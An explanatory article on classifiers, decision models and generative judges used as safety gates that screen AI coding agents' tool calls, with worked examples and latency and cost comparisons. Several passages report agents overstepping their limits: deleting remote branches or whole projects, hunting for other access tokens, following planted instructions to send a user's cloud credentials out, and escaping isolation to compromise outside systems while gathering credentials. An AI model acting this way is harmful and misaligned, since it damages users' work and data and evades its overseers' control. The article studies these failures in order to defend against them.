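# Classifiers as safety gates on AI agents' actions: what fixed-label screening catches and what it misses

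## What is a safety gate on an agent's actions, and why use a classifier for it?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a mail service. A safety gate checks a tool call after the agent requests it and before it runs. The gate allows the call, blocks it or asks a person to decide. Some gates make this decision with a classifier, a model that outputs only a label from a fixed set, or a probability for each label in the set. The simplest set has two labels, safe and dangerous.

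The need for such gates is clearest with coding agents, many of which run on a developer's own machine with the developer's privileges. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. Among cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent of the losses could not be fully recovered. Public reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misuse files, but they do show the ways it happens.

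### From a request to a command

A language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, carries out its actions. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with prose or with a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the call and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call, and so on until the task ends. This cycle is called the agent loop, and a session can repeat it hundreds of times. OpenAI describes the same loop for its coding agent Codex. In Anthropic's version, developers can attach code that changes or blocks a tool call before it runs. A safety gate belongs at this point, while the call is still only a proposed action.

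Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a model-based gate replaces most requests for human approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a case in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in git, the usual system for keeping versions of code, and it can exist on the developer's machine, on a shared server, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, which changes nothing, then built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. In git, such a command typically reads `git push origin --delete`, followed by the branch names.

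The gate checks that command before it runs and blocks it, because the request was vague, the deletion would be destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The harness returns the refusal to the agent as if it were the tool's result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. The agent can then continue, for instance by asking which branches the user meant. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user for input. Without a gate, the command would have run. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction.

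The command itself is ordinary, and a developer who had asked to delete exactly those server branches would have wanted it to run. A gate therefore has to weigh both what a command does and the authorization scope, meaning which actions the user has permitted on which targets.

### Why agents propose dangerous actions

Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to overeagerness, the first of four reasons it gives for dangerous actions. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but does more to reach it than the user would approve. In another case from the same log, an agent hit an authentication error and started searching configuration files for other access tokens. Such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like sensible problem-solving. Zhong and colleagues found 50 reports of agents widening their task in this way. One agent had permission to delete only the files it had created,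 but it deleted all the project's code. Newer models still do this. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its model Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals.

In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent is wrong about what its action will touch. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* relayed such a case from TechRadar. The agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes.

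An agent can also be misled by a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Zhong and colleagues counted 21 reports of this. The planted text can also arrive through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt. Its routine setup steps included one that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials in 24 of those runs. A gate that compares actions with the user's wishes has little evidence of an attack here, because the user entered the instruction.

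The last source is a goal of the agent's own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, but later evidence is less clear. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolation in July, exchanged messages through an improvised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of them stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group. These agents ran under reduced safeguards, and the incident began as an attempt to cheat on very hard tasks. It is evidence that agents can pick up goals from one another, which is weaker than evidence that an agent started with a hidden plan. Anthropic later assessed four incidents in which its own models had broken into real systems, and found recklessness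 in pursuit of the task but no goals beyond it.

A gate doesn't need to distinguish between these causes, because the proposed action should be blocked in every case. The cause does matter to the gate's developers. Anthropic tuned its gate to overeagerness and honest mistakes, the two causes for which it had real examples from internal testing.

### The alternatives to a classifier

The obvious gate is a person, and Claude Code launched with one. It asked the user for approval before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Within weeks Anthropic noticed what it calls approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97 per cent.

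Those figures alone do not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they are able to say no. This comparison is weak evidence of carelessness at best, because people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. Better evidence comes from a controlled comparison, discussed later, in which most human reviewers approved a planted dangerous command.

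*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a survey of 203 users of coding agents, that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was not significantly lower among people who read the agent's code carefully (61 per cent) than among everyone else (67 per cent). It was higher among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who reported none (43 per cent). The sample was not representative and the answers relied on memory, so the exact shares are less reliable than the overall pattern. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another study of practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

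Paying attention to each approval prompt would not be enough, because the command shown may reveal very little about what will run. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run any code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python".

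A harness can automatically compare each command with a list of forbidden patterns and block those that match. Some products ship with more than a hundred such rules. These rules match a command's wording, but the harm comes from its effect. To prevent deletion, a list would have to cover `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways of removing a file. Lists of permitted commands have the opposite weakness, because a command on the list can still do harm. Attackers have used unusual arguments to make permitted commands run their own code. Zhong and colleagues traced 52 of their 290 reports to filters of this sort. A list also doesn't take the user's request into account, so a rule against deleting server branches would block the deletion even when the developer had asked for it.

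A sandbox instead limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes one in which the agent can change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. Within those limits it works without asking permission, which cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal use. A sandbox's protection doesn't depend on the cause of the danger. In the phishing exercise, a block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft even though the user had typed the instruction.

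But a useful agent must be able to change some things, and it can damage anything it can change. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak what it can read, and that one with a writable project folder can still alter the code in it. Of the cases that Zhong and colleagues could place, 42 per cent involved harm outside the project folder, where a sandbox might have helped. In the rest, the harm stayed inside the folder. Network restrictions have a similar gap. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork had to reach the company's own servers, so its sandbox allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents through that address to an attacker's account. Sandboxes also block some legitimate work, such as test suites that need files outside the sandbox. Some harnesses then offer to rerun the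 failed command without the sandbox, so a tired human reviewer again has to decide whether to allow it.

The remaining option is to run the agent without any check. Claude Code's command-line flag for this is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and by August 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in the corresponding mode. Automatic approval of this kind contributed to the misuse in 80 of the 290 reports. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

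A classifier is an attempt to get a person's kind of judgement without the fatigue. Unlike a list of strings, it can assess a proposed command together with the user's request, and it can distinguish between two actions that a sandbox would equally permit. It can also work alongside other defences. In OpenAI's arrangement, the agent runs in a sandbox and a model reviews only the actions that would reach outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. OpenAI's reviewer is a generative judge, a language model that writes text before giving its verdict, but a classifier could fill the same role.

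A classifier can only estimate how likely an action is to be dangerous, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

### Two kinds of error

A gate can err by letting a dangerous action through or by blocking an acceptable one. Suppose a classifier gives every proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold of 0.5. The counts below are invented and cover 100 dangerous and 1,000 acceptable actions.

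| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Acceptable actions | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the gate lets through, which is 12 out of 100, or 12 per cent, in this example. Many papers call it the false-negative rate, or report its complement, recall, which is 88 per cent here. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that the gate stops, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2 per cent. Each rate is a share of its own row's total, so neither depends on how common dangerous actions are. In real traffic they are much rarer than in this example.

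Suppose the deletion of the server branches had scored 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, it is one of the 12 misses. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch it and might reduce the misses to 4, but many harmless commands also score between 0.2 and 0.5, so the false blocks might rise from 20 to 90. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might reduce the false blocks to 3 but increase the misses to 35. Changing the threshold does not make the classifier any better at telling dangerous actions from acceptable ones. A threshold could avoid both kinds of error only if the classifier scored every dangerous action higher than every acceptable one.

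| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 0.3% |

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In Claude Code, a false block usually means one more attempt, because the agent receives the refusal and tries something else, whereas a miss can destroy a production database. That difference is a reason to set the threshold low, but users who meet too many needless blocks can switch the gate off, just as they can when they meet too many prompts. The same tradeoff applies to gates without a numerical score. The quick first check in auto mode outputs only yes or no, and Anthropic gave it a written instruction to err on the side of blocking.

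## How does a classifier reach its verdict, and how does a generative model differ?

The score that a gate compares with its threshold can come from very different models. Three kinds are classifiers. An encoder trained on labelled commands has one output for each label. A language model can answer with a single word, such as "unsafe". A decision model receives its questions and their possible answers with each request and returns probabilities. The fourth kind, a generative judge, is not a classifier. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict.

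The command `git push --force origin main` illustrates how a classifier and a generative model differ. Pushing copies a developer's commits (saved changes) to a shared server. `origin` is git's usual name for the server's copy of the project, and `main` is usually its principal branch. An ordinary push fails if the server's branch has commits that the developer's machine lacks. With `--force`, git replaces the server's branch anyway, which removes those commits from it. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test and push the result. The agent fixes the test, but the ordinary push fails because a colleague pushed an hour earlier, so the agent proposes the forced push.

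### An encoder trained on commands

Companies screened human operators' commands before they had agents to screen. In large cloud systems, operators often reach production machines through an intermediate server that checks each command before passing it on. These checks usually relied on a set of rules. *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (Notaro, Haeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained to replace the rules at Huawei. The classifier sorts commands into SAFE, RISKY (the command may do irreversible damage and needs higher privileges) and BLOCKED (it will do irreversible damage and must never run).

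Small differences in spelling can greatly change a command's risk. In one of the paper's examples, `echo 'kill 7890'` only prints text. If backticks replace the quotation marks, the shell runs the `kill` command and stops a process.

The classifier first splits the command into tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Its vocabulary of 20,000 tokens comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Common strings become single tokens, while a rare file name breaks into several. The forced push might become `git`, `push`, `--force`, `origin` and `main`.

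Each token then becomes a vector, here a list of 256 numbers. The vectors pass through four layers of a small version of BERT, a widely used encoder (a network that turns text into vectors rather than into more text). In each layer, attention updates every token's vector using the vectors of the others, so the vector for `push` reflects the presence of `--force`. The result is a vector *h* that represents the whole command.

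A final layer turns *h* into one score per label. It holds a row of weights *w* and a constant *b* for each label, and label *i* gets the score *z_i = w_i · h + b_i*. These scores can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

```
p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_K))
```

*K* is the number of labels, here three. Suppose the forced push gets scores of 1.2 for SAFE, 2.6 for RISKY and −0.8 for BLOCKED. These scores and all later ones for this command are invented. The exponentials are 3.32, 13.46 and 0.45, which add up to 17.23, so the probabilities are 0.19, 0.78 and 0.03. Huawei's classifier picks the most probable label, RISKY. A gate with a threshold could instead add the probabilities of the two dangerous labels and compare the total, 0.81, with the threshold.

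Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so the labels compete. That suits labels that exclude each other, but a command can both delete data and send data to an outsider. For labels that can overlap, a classifier applies the sigmoid function to each score separately:

```
p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(-z_i))
```

The sigmoid turns scores of 2.0 for "deletes data", −3.0 for "sends data outside" and −1.5 for "weakens security" into probabilities of 0.88, 0.05 and 0.18, which need not add up to one. With only two labels that exclude each other, softmax gives "dangerous" the same probability as applying the sigmoid to the "dangerous" score minus the "safe" score.

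The weights come from training in two stages. Notaro and colleagues first collected 71,164 shell scripts from public code and trained the model to fill in the 15 per cent of tokens they had hidden and to predict whether one command followed another in a script. This stage needs no labels and teaches the model how commands normally fit together. The second stage used 47,158 labelled commands from Huawei's production systems, with a tenth held back for testing. Experts had checked and corrected the labels, which the old rules had produced.

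In the second stage, each example moves the scores in proportion to the error. If the experts had labelled the forced push RISKY, the target probabilities would be 1 for RISKY and 0 for SAFE and BLOCKED. Training would raise the RISKY score in proportion to its shortfall of 0.22, and lower the SAFE and BLOCKED scores in proportion to their probabilities of 0.19 and 0.03. A command that the classifier already labels correctly with near certainty barely changes the scores.

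The classifier correctly labelled 91.6 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test set, and 97 per cent of its danger labels were right. It identified 87.5 per cent of the BLOCKED commands, but that figure is imprecise because they made up only about 0.3 per cent of the data. The test set contained around fourteen of them, so one more or one fewer correct label would change the figure by about seven percentage points. An older type of network in the same comparison correctly labelled 79 per cent of dangerous commands overall but none of the BLOCKED ones, so a classifier can have a good overall score and still fail completely on the rarest and most severe label.

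The source of the labels also limits what these results show. If the rules and the experts both mistook a dangerous command for a safe one, it would be labeled SAFE in both training and the test, and the classifier would be scored as correct for passing it. However, the classifier did catch several risky commands that the rules had missed, which the researchers found by examining cases where the two disagreed.

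In this design, the labels exist only as rows of weights in the final layer. Adding a fourth label, say for commands that rewrite shared history, means adding a row, collecting examples of such commands and training again. The earlier layers can stay, which saves much of the work. Notaro and colleagues describe giving the same network a different final layer to sort commands by function, such as networking or file handling. Because of the first stage of training, their model needed about a tenth as many labelled commands as the older methods to do equally well.

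The Huawei classifier receives only the command, so it would give the forced push the same 0.81 whether the user had asked for it, forbidden it or never mentioned it. An encoder could also take the user's request as input, but only if its training examples included requests.

### A language model that answers with one token

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, uses softmax to convert the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. To make it a classifier, a developer writes a prompt containing the rules, the user's request and the proposed action, asks for "safe" or "unsafe", and stops generation after the first token.

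Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is a language model tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Its prompt contains a list of forbidden categories and the conversation to check. The first token it generates is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the categories that apply. The probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as the score. The original categories concern conversations, such as talk of violence or illegal weapons, and none of them covers overwriting a colleague's work, so a gate for shell commands would need its own list.

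For the forced push, the model might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.55 and "safe" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is spread over all the other tokens, including those that would begin a sentence like "It depends". To score only the two labels, a gate divides each probability by their sum, so "unsafe" gets 0.55 / 0.90, or 0.61. This is the same as applying softmax to the two label tokens alone. The division discards the 0.10, which was the only sign that neither label fitted well.

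A gate that uses these probabilities has to add together the variants of each label, because the model treats the same word with a space or an underscore as a different token. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, lists what a general model returned when the expected answers were "good", "bad" and "neutral". "Good" appeared three times, as the bare word, with a space in front and with an underscore. "Bad" had a probability of about one in a million here, so the variants hardly mattered, but in a close case they could move a score across the threshold.

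Some models do not return the probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model when it came out in September, does not. A gate built on such a model gets the word "unsafe" without a score, so its developers can adjust the balance of errors only by rewording the prompt. Auto mode's quick first check works this way.

With a generative model, the labels are in the prompt, so adding one takes only a sentence. How well the model applies the new label depends on its general training and, if it has been tuned, on how closely the label resembles those used in tuning. An untuned model may also begin a sentence or refuse the task instead of giving a label, so the harness needs a rule for that case unless it restricts the model's output to the permitted tokens.

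### Decision models

In September 2026 a San Francisco company called TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that does not write text. TypeSafe calls it a "System One model". In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) prefers the name "decision model", which describes its use better. OpenAI followed on 6 October with a test version of its Decisions API, which lets programs request decisions from a model. Microsoft has also released a model, called Microsoft-Decision-1.

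A request to Jev has two parts. The first is the state, which holds the material to judge. It can be a single text, a list of texts or a set of named fields. The second is a set of questions about the state, and TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types:

- A *noul* question asks whether a statement is true and returns one number between 0 and 1. The name is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes-or-no events.
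- A *choice* question offers a list of options, up to 255 of them, and returns the chosen option with a probability for each.
- A *score* question offers ordered levels, such as low to critical, and returns a probability for each level and a position on the scale.

The score can fall between two levels on the scale. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) shows the format with a made-up response in which level 1 has a probability of 0.1 and level 2 has 0.9. The score is 1.9, the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities. Choice and score answers also include a separate confidence value.

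Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel and independently. A language model would write the answers one after another, and each answer would affect the next. Because Jev's answers are independent, a long list of questions doesn't disturb any single answer, but the answers can contradict each other. Jev can rate a command as almost certainly destructive and choose "allow" in the same response, so the developer's code has to reconcile the two.

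TypeSafe has not made public how Jev gets from the state to the probabilities. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the launch post by TypeSafe's founder (Almeida, 2026), mentions a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. TypeSafe has released neither the weights nor a model card, which usually describes a model's training and limits. The format does not depend on TypeSafe's methods. Willison reports that within a week other developers had built imitations on top of freely available language models. OpenAI's Decisions API runs on GPT-6 Luna, which also generates text through the company's other interfaces.

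Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) presents a design for using the company's decision model as an action gate. The state has three fields: the user's task, the context (whatever the agent read while planning, such as files, emails and tool output) and the proposed action. Because the task and context are separate, the model can judge whether an action follows from the user's instruction or from something the agent read, as in a prompt injection.

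The gate asks five questions about every action. For the forced push, the task would be "fix the failing test and push", the context would include git's message that the server has newer commits, and the answers might look like this:

| Question | Type | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the action within the task? | noul | 0.22 |
| Is it destructive? | noul | 0.91 |
| Does it come from injected instructions? | noul | 0.03 |
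| How risky is it? (0 = low, 3 = critical) | score | 2.1 |
| What should happen? | choice | allow 0.11, ask a person 0.68, block 0.21 |

Ordinary code then makes the gate's decision by applying thresholds to these numbers, alongside a fixed rule check. For instance, a developer could have the gate send an action to a person if it scores above 0.7 for "destructive" and below 0.5 for "within the task". The forced push meets both conditions.

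As with a prompted language model, the developer supplies the labels with the request. To cover rewritten history, the developer adds a sixth question asking whether the action would remove other people's commits from a shared branch, and the model answers it from the next request on. This requires no new examples or training, but the new question is untested, and how well the gate works now depends on its wording.

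It is therefore important that small changes in wording do not change the answer. Microsoft reports that its model never changed an answer when testers paraphrased, reversed or shuffled the options, and changed 1.3 per cent of answers on average across all the alterations they tried. These figures measure only consistency, so the model could still be giving the same wrong answer each time.

Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) notes that customers cannot train Jev on their own examples and that they all share the same weights. Huawei's engineers, by contrast, could collect the commands their encoder got wrong and retrain it. A developer who finds that Jev keeps approving force pushes can only rephrase the question, add information to the state or write a rule in code.

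TypeSafe advises asking only questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds and splitting anything harder into parts. "Would this command overwrite a colleague's commits?" meets that standard if git's error message is in the state. If the message is missing, rewording the question won't help. Adding everything to the state doesn't solve the problem either. TypeSafe AI's *Jev*, which announces a later version, explains that the company limits the length of requests because the model becomes less reliable on long ones.

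### Can a decision model hallucinate?

Almeida's launch post claims that Jev "*can't* hallucinate" and, more narrowly, that it never makes a type error, meaning it never returns an answer of the wrong form. The narrower claim is sound, because a model that only computes probabilities for the options in the request cannot return any other option. This is useful in a gate because the harness never has to interpret a paragraph, a refusal or an invented label.

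Hallucination usually means that a model presents made-up information as fact. A decision model cannot invent a file name or quote a permission that the user never gave, but it can return 0.97 for "Is the action within the task?" when the action is a forced push that the user never requested. The gate then treats the push as permitted, just as it would if a language model had written "the user approved this".

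In normal use, the short list of options that the developer supplies keeps Jev from making things up. That protection is gone if the options are letters, because Jev can then write text, which can be as false as any other. In one of the experiments that Willison collected, a developer named Kyle Pena turned Jev into a chatbot by repeatedly asking it which symbol should come next in a reply. The chatbot was terrible, but it did produce text.

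Willison also asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?". It rated Cupertino highest and East Palo Alto lowest. The question has no factual answer, and a person might have asked what "good" meant, but Jev returned a number for every city, in the same form as its answers to sensible questions.

In TypeSafe's own tests, Jev's answers matched the reference answers 67.8 per cent of the time across four business workflows, compared with 74.1 per cent for the best general model, according to Botmonster Tech. The reference answers were an average of two stronger models' answers, so the figures measure agreement with those models more than accuracy. Jev did worst on processing invoices, at 61.8 per cent, and TypeSafe's documentation warns that it cannot count, do arithmetic or compare dates. TypeSafe's staff wrote the workflows, none of which involved screening an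 agent's commands.

Almeida defends Jev by saying that its probabilities are calibrated. In a calibrated model, answers with a probability of 0.95 are right 95 per cent of the time. That helps a gate decide when to involve a person, but it does not rule out confident errors. If such a model rated 1,000 commands as safe with a probability of 0.95 each, about 50 would be dangerous. Calibration is also an average over the kinds of input someone has tested, and an attacker trying to get one command through will look for inputs where the calibration fails.

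Karo and ToxSec (2026), in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, therefore treat Jev as a cheap sensor for suspicious tool calls. They warn that it can be confidently wrong and should not serve as the authorization mechanism, which grants permission. That seems the right reading of the launch claim. The fixed set of answers guarantees that the gate's code can parse the verdict, but the verdict could still be wrong, so it needs testing like any other classifier's.

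### A judge that writes before it decides

A generative judge can start from the same information as a decision model: the user's request, what the agent has read and the proposed action. It then writes text, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. It gives its verdict last, so it computes the verdict from both the original information and the text it has already written.

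For the forced push, a judge might write that the user asked for a push, that the ordinary push failed because the server had newer commits, that forcing it would remove those commits, and that nothing in the request permits this. It would then refuse and suggest that the agent first merge the colleague's work. Each step is easy once the previous one is written down. A classifier has to work all of this out in a single pass through the network, or its developer has to break the problem into separate questions in advance.

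The difference also has a mathematical form. A classifier computes *P(label | x)*, the probability of a label given the input *x*. A judge first produces some reasoning *r* and then a label that depends on both, so the overall probability of a label is a sum over everything it might have written:

```
P(label | x) = sum over r of  P(r | x) × P(label | x, r)
```

In practice, a judge usually writes only one *r*. Most judges pick their tokens partly at random, so a second run on the same command may produce different reasoning and a different verdict. The probability of the verdict token doesn't fully reflect this uncertainty, because it depends on the reasoning already written. Once the judge has written that the push would destroy a colleague's work, "deny" may be nearly certain, even if another run would have missed the colleague's commits. To learn how uncertain the judge is, a developer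 has to run it several times and count the verdicts.

A judge's written instructions contain both its labels and the reasons for applying them. Its developer can add a label in a sentence and can also describe exceptions, such as allowing forced pushes on a branch that only the agent uses. The harness still needs an answer it can act on, so the judge's text normally has to end in one of a few fixed words. OpenAI's automatic review, which the company opened to outside agent developers on 30 October 2026, likewise ends in approval or denial.

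A judge can hallucinate. It may write that the user approved the force push earlier in the conversation, and allow the command on that basis. Anyone who checks the record can see that this claim is false, whereas a classifier that makes the same mistake leaves only a low score.

### Explaining, asking and finding that no label fits

Willison's main objection to Jev is that it returns only a number, without showing which part of the input produced it. The same is true of an encoder and of a language model that stops after one token. If the language model then wrote a reason, that reason could not have influenced the label, because the label came first.

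Asking a classifier several questions partly explains its verdict. The forced push scored 0.91 for "destructive" and 0.03 for "injected", so the developer can see what kind of danger the model found, but not which words led to it. To find those words, the developer can change the input and score it again. If removing `--force` lowered the encoder's score from 0.81 to 0.15, the flag was the reason for the high score. Classifiers use little enough compute to make such experiments practical, and Willison considers these experiments more important for decision models than for ordinary language models.

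A generative judge routinely produces an explanation with its verdict, but Willison points out that there is no guarantee a language model's justification of its decision is accurate. The explanation is still useful in a refusal, because "this would delete a colleague's commits" helps the agent more than "blocked". With a classifier, the harness can only attach a message that someone wrote beforehand for each label.

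A classifier can send a case to a person if it has a label for doing so, as Microsoft's does, but it cannot write a question for that person to answer. The person sees the command and perhaps the scores, and has to work out what is in doubt. A generative judge could write a specific question, such as whether the user wants to discard the three commits a colleague pushed that morning.

The designs differ most when no label fits. Softmax divides the whole probability among its labels, whatever the input. Sigmoid scores can all be low, but they are also low for a harmless command, so they don't distinguish a strange case from a safe one. A decision model can return "none of these" only if the developer listed it as an option. Copes's sample request includes such an option, "unrelated", for products that are not aimed at developers. A judge can write that the command is unlike anything its instructions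 cover, but this changes the outcome only if the harness acts on more than the final "allow" or "deny".

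## What does a classifier gain in speed, cost and control?

Every tool call has to wait for the gate's decision, and a long session can contain hundreds of calls. A classifier keeps the delay short because it generates no written reasoning. It also returns a number, which ordinary code can compare with a threshold, store and check again later.

### Why a single pass is quicker

A language model reads its whole prompt in one pass through the network and works on all the tokens in parallel. Writing is slower because each new token needs another pass. The first token comes out of the reading pass, so a judge that writes *n* tokens takes roughly

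```
time = t_read + (n - 1) × t_token
```

Suppose a model takes 100 milliseconds to read its input and produce the first token, then 20 milliseconds for each further token. A one-word verdict takes 100 milliseconds, while a 200-token judgement takes about four seconds. Generating the extra tokens also occupies the hardware for longer, which raises the cost. An encoder or a decision model generates no text, so it needs only the time to read the input.

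Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, compared two ways of getting answer probabilities from a single model, Gemma-4-31B. The questions came from business workflows, and each had two to five possible answers. Reading the probabilities directly from the model took a median of 0.67 seconds per request, while having the model write them out as text took 28.5 seconds. Accuracy was practically the same, at 74.2 per cent for reading and 74.1 per cent for writing.

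The gap in time would often be smaller than in this set-up, because here the model wrote a separate reply to every question in a request. When Rafe and Das ran many requests together, reading cost 2.2 cents per thousand decisions and writing cost 6.2 cents.

The written replies contained only probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering costs more. Another model in the study, Qwen3.6-27B, cost 5.8 cents per thousand decisions when read directly and 62 cents when it reasoned first. Reasoning did not improve its accuracy on the workflow questions (72.1 per cent, against 73.3 without it) and helped slightly in sorting requests into 150 categories (92.8 against 91.2). None of these tasks involved judging an agent's commands, which may require combining several facts, so reasoning could matter more there.

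### Measured times and prices

Fixed rules are faster than models. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes a gate called AgentWarden. It first compares each tool call with a list of banned tools and dangerous patterns, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds. Most calls that pass then go to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, tuned on 273 labelled calls, which takes about 800 milliseconds.

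In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) timed hosted decision models as they answered 27 questions about each tool call. Jev 1.14 took a median of 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests, while OpenAI's Decisions API took 190 milliseconds and cost $1.40. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small general model that wrote its probabilities as text, took about 1.4 seconds.

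A gate that writes an analysis of each step takes longer still. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TRIAD, which added 5.1 seconds per step on average, including the time the agent spent revising its plans.

| Check | Typical time | Price per 1,000 requests | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWarden, fixed rules | 0.1 ms | not given | local |
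| DeBERTa-v3-large, a trained encoder (Rafe and Das) | 58 ms | not given | one L4 graphics card |
| Jev 1.14 (Beno) | 120 ms | $0.46 | hosted |
| OpenAI Decisions API (Beno) | 190 ms | $1.40 | hosted |
| AgentWarden, 1.5-billion-parameter model | about 800 ms | not given | local |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, written probabilities (Beno) | 1,392 ms | $2.03 | hosted |
| TRIAD, written analysis | 5,100 ms | not given | one A100 graphics card |

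These times come from tests with different hardware, inputs and network connections, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. The table does not show that a model with 1.5 billion parameters is inherently slower than Jev. Location alone can change a hosted model's response time considerably. When Rafe and Das sent the same 40 requests to Jev from a second location, the median rose from 139 to 248 milliseconds. Load can also affect response time. Perplexity Decider v1.2, one of the models Beno tested, took 2.4 seconds in the week of its launch and half a second two weeks later.

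The decision-model format does not guarantee speed. The slowest model in Beno's comparison, Upstage's Solar Decide, took a median of 6.7 seconds. Some providers also charge for the text of the action again with every question, so doubling the number of rules can nearly double the price.

Over a session of 300 tool calls, a check of 120 milliseconds adds 36 seconds and costs about 14 cents at Jev's price, while a check of 5.1 seconds adds more than 25 minutes. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the agent took 1.9 seconds to plan a step without a gate, so the written analysis more than tripled the time per step.

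### Can a small classifier match a general model?

A fast classifier is of little use if it makes many more mistakes than a slower model. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared a small trained classifier with a general language model on the related job of deciding, before an agent starts work, what it may do. The classifier reads a description of the task and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The agent receives only those permissions. Unlike a classifier that screens single commands, this one doesn't examine how the agent uses the permissions it receives.

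The data were 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Noyan fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters, on 500 of them and kept 100 for testing. Training took about 14 minutes on one modest graphics card. The general model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It received the list of permissions and six worked examples, and returned a confidence value for each permission.

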